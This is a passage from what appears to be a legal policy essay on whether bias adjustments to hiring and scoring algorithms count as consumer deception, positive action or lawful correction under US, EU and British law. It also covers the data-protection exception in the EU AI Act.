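In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, proposed that a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers an AI system away from accurate answers towards some other goal without telling them. This could affect any developer who corrects a score. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that the proposal mentions Colorado's first law, which the state had already repealed. In April a Justice Department official had similarly accused such laws of forcing AI models "to produce false results".

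This reasoning works for some adjustments. If a vendor advertises the best available prediction of job performance but secretly adds 8 points to correct a bias of only 4, its customers get a less accurate prediction than it promised. The same could be true of a language model that rates identical résumés differently depending on the applicant's name, and a customer who wants the most qualified applicant would probably want to know that it does.

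But the unadjusted score is often the less accurate one. Arnold and colleagues made a bail score more accurate by correcting for the defendants whom judges had detained, and Isley and colleagues made an admissions score more accurate by restricting its inputs. A vendor might mislead customers without adjusting anything if it sold the overgenerous outcome model from the worked example as a prediction for all applicants.

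A sensible rule against deception would compare a score with the best evidence of how all applicants would do, and with what the company claimed about the score. The size of the company's adjustment would not be enough to show whether the score was deceptive. Where past selection has left many applicants' outcomes unknown, the company and the regulator may both be unable to tell whether the original or the adjusted score is more accurate, so it would be risky for either to promise accuracy.

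An American employer could avoid a charge of deception by announcing that it adds points for race, but the announcement would be strong evidence of disparate treatment. Disclosure is much easier for an employer that has removed a biased rating or corrected for missing outcomes, because it can explain the change as an improvement in accuracy.

### Positive action in Europe and Britain

EU law allows positive action, but the Court of Justice interprets this permission narrowly. In *Kalanke* (1995), the court rejected a rule in Bremen, Germany, that automatically preferred an equally qualified woman where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer would still consider whether reasons specific to a male candidate justified choosing him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could require a university to appoint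 a less qualified woman over a man if the gap in their qualifications was not too large.

A fixed bonus is hard to defend under these cases because it applies automatically and can put a weaker candidate ahead of a stronger one. A quota within a ranking has the same problems. A preference between tied candidates is easier to defend if a person then assesses each candidate individually.

Section 159 of the Equality Act 2010 sets a similar rule for recruitment and promotion in Britain. An employer may prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group if she is "as qualified as" the other candidate. The preference must be proportionate, and the employer must not have a policy of routinely preferring the group. The flags that Thomas and colleagues propose suit this rule better than a bonus does, because the employer decides in each case whether to act on one.

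The meaning of "as qualified as" matters when scores are imprecise. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled against Cheshire Police, which had treated everyone who passed its interviews as equally qualified and then given priority to candidates from under-represented groups. A pass mark is a crude way to define a tie, since some people pass by a wide margin. An employer that could show its scores were accurate only to within 3 points would have a better argument for treating a 68 and a 67 as equal, but not an 82 and a 67.

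*The Neutrality Fallacy* argues that many algorithmic corrections are not positive action. Calling them that assumes the uncorrected system was neutral, so any change must be a preference. If the system was already discriminating, the correction only stops the firm from breaking the law, and the strict limits on positive action should not apply. This is close to Kim's argument, but EU law gives it firmer support in one respect, by forbidding neutral rules that put a group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. American lenders, for example, currently face much less pressure of that kind from their federal regulator.

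In the points example, the argument applies well to the 4-point correction but not to the 8-point bonus, which favours a weaker candidate. A designer who closes the gap between two groups may be making a correction or giving a bonus, so the employer's legal position depends on evidence it may not have.

Even a correct adjustment could be direct discrimination if it uses a candidate's group when the decision is made. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on risk statistics. An employer would face less legal risk if it could correct the data or the label instead and score all new applicants with the same formula.

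European designers also need permission to use some of the data a correction requires. EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things. Sex and age are not among them, so a designer can check a hiring score for bias against women more easily than for bias against an ethnic minority.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems use the restricted data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many programs for hiring and credit scoring. Providers first had to establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They also had to limit who could see the restricted data, keep it from other organisations, and delete it once they had corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission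 proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to organisations that only use them, as part of the package that led to the amendments of 2026.

The exception deals only with data protection. A provider may use ethnicity to discover that a score underrates a minority by 4 points, but discrimination law still determines whether an employer may then add 4 points to each minority applicant's score. The duty to delete the data is also easier to meet with some methods than others. A provider that reweights its training records can delete the data afterwards, whereas separate cut-offs require the employer to know the ethnicity of every new applicant.
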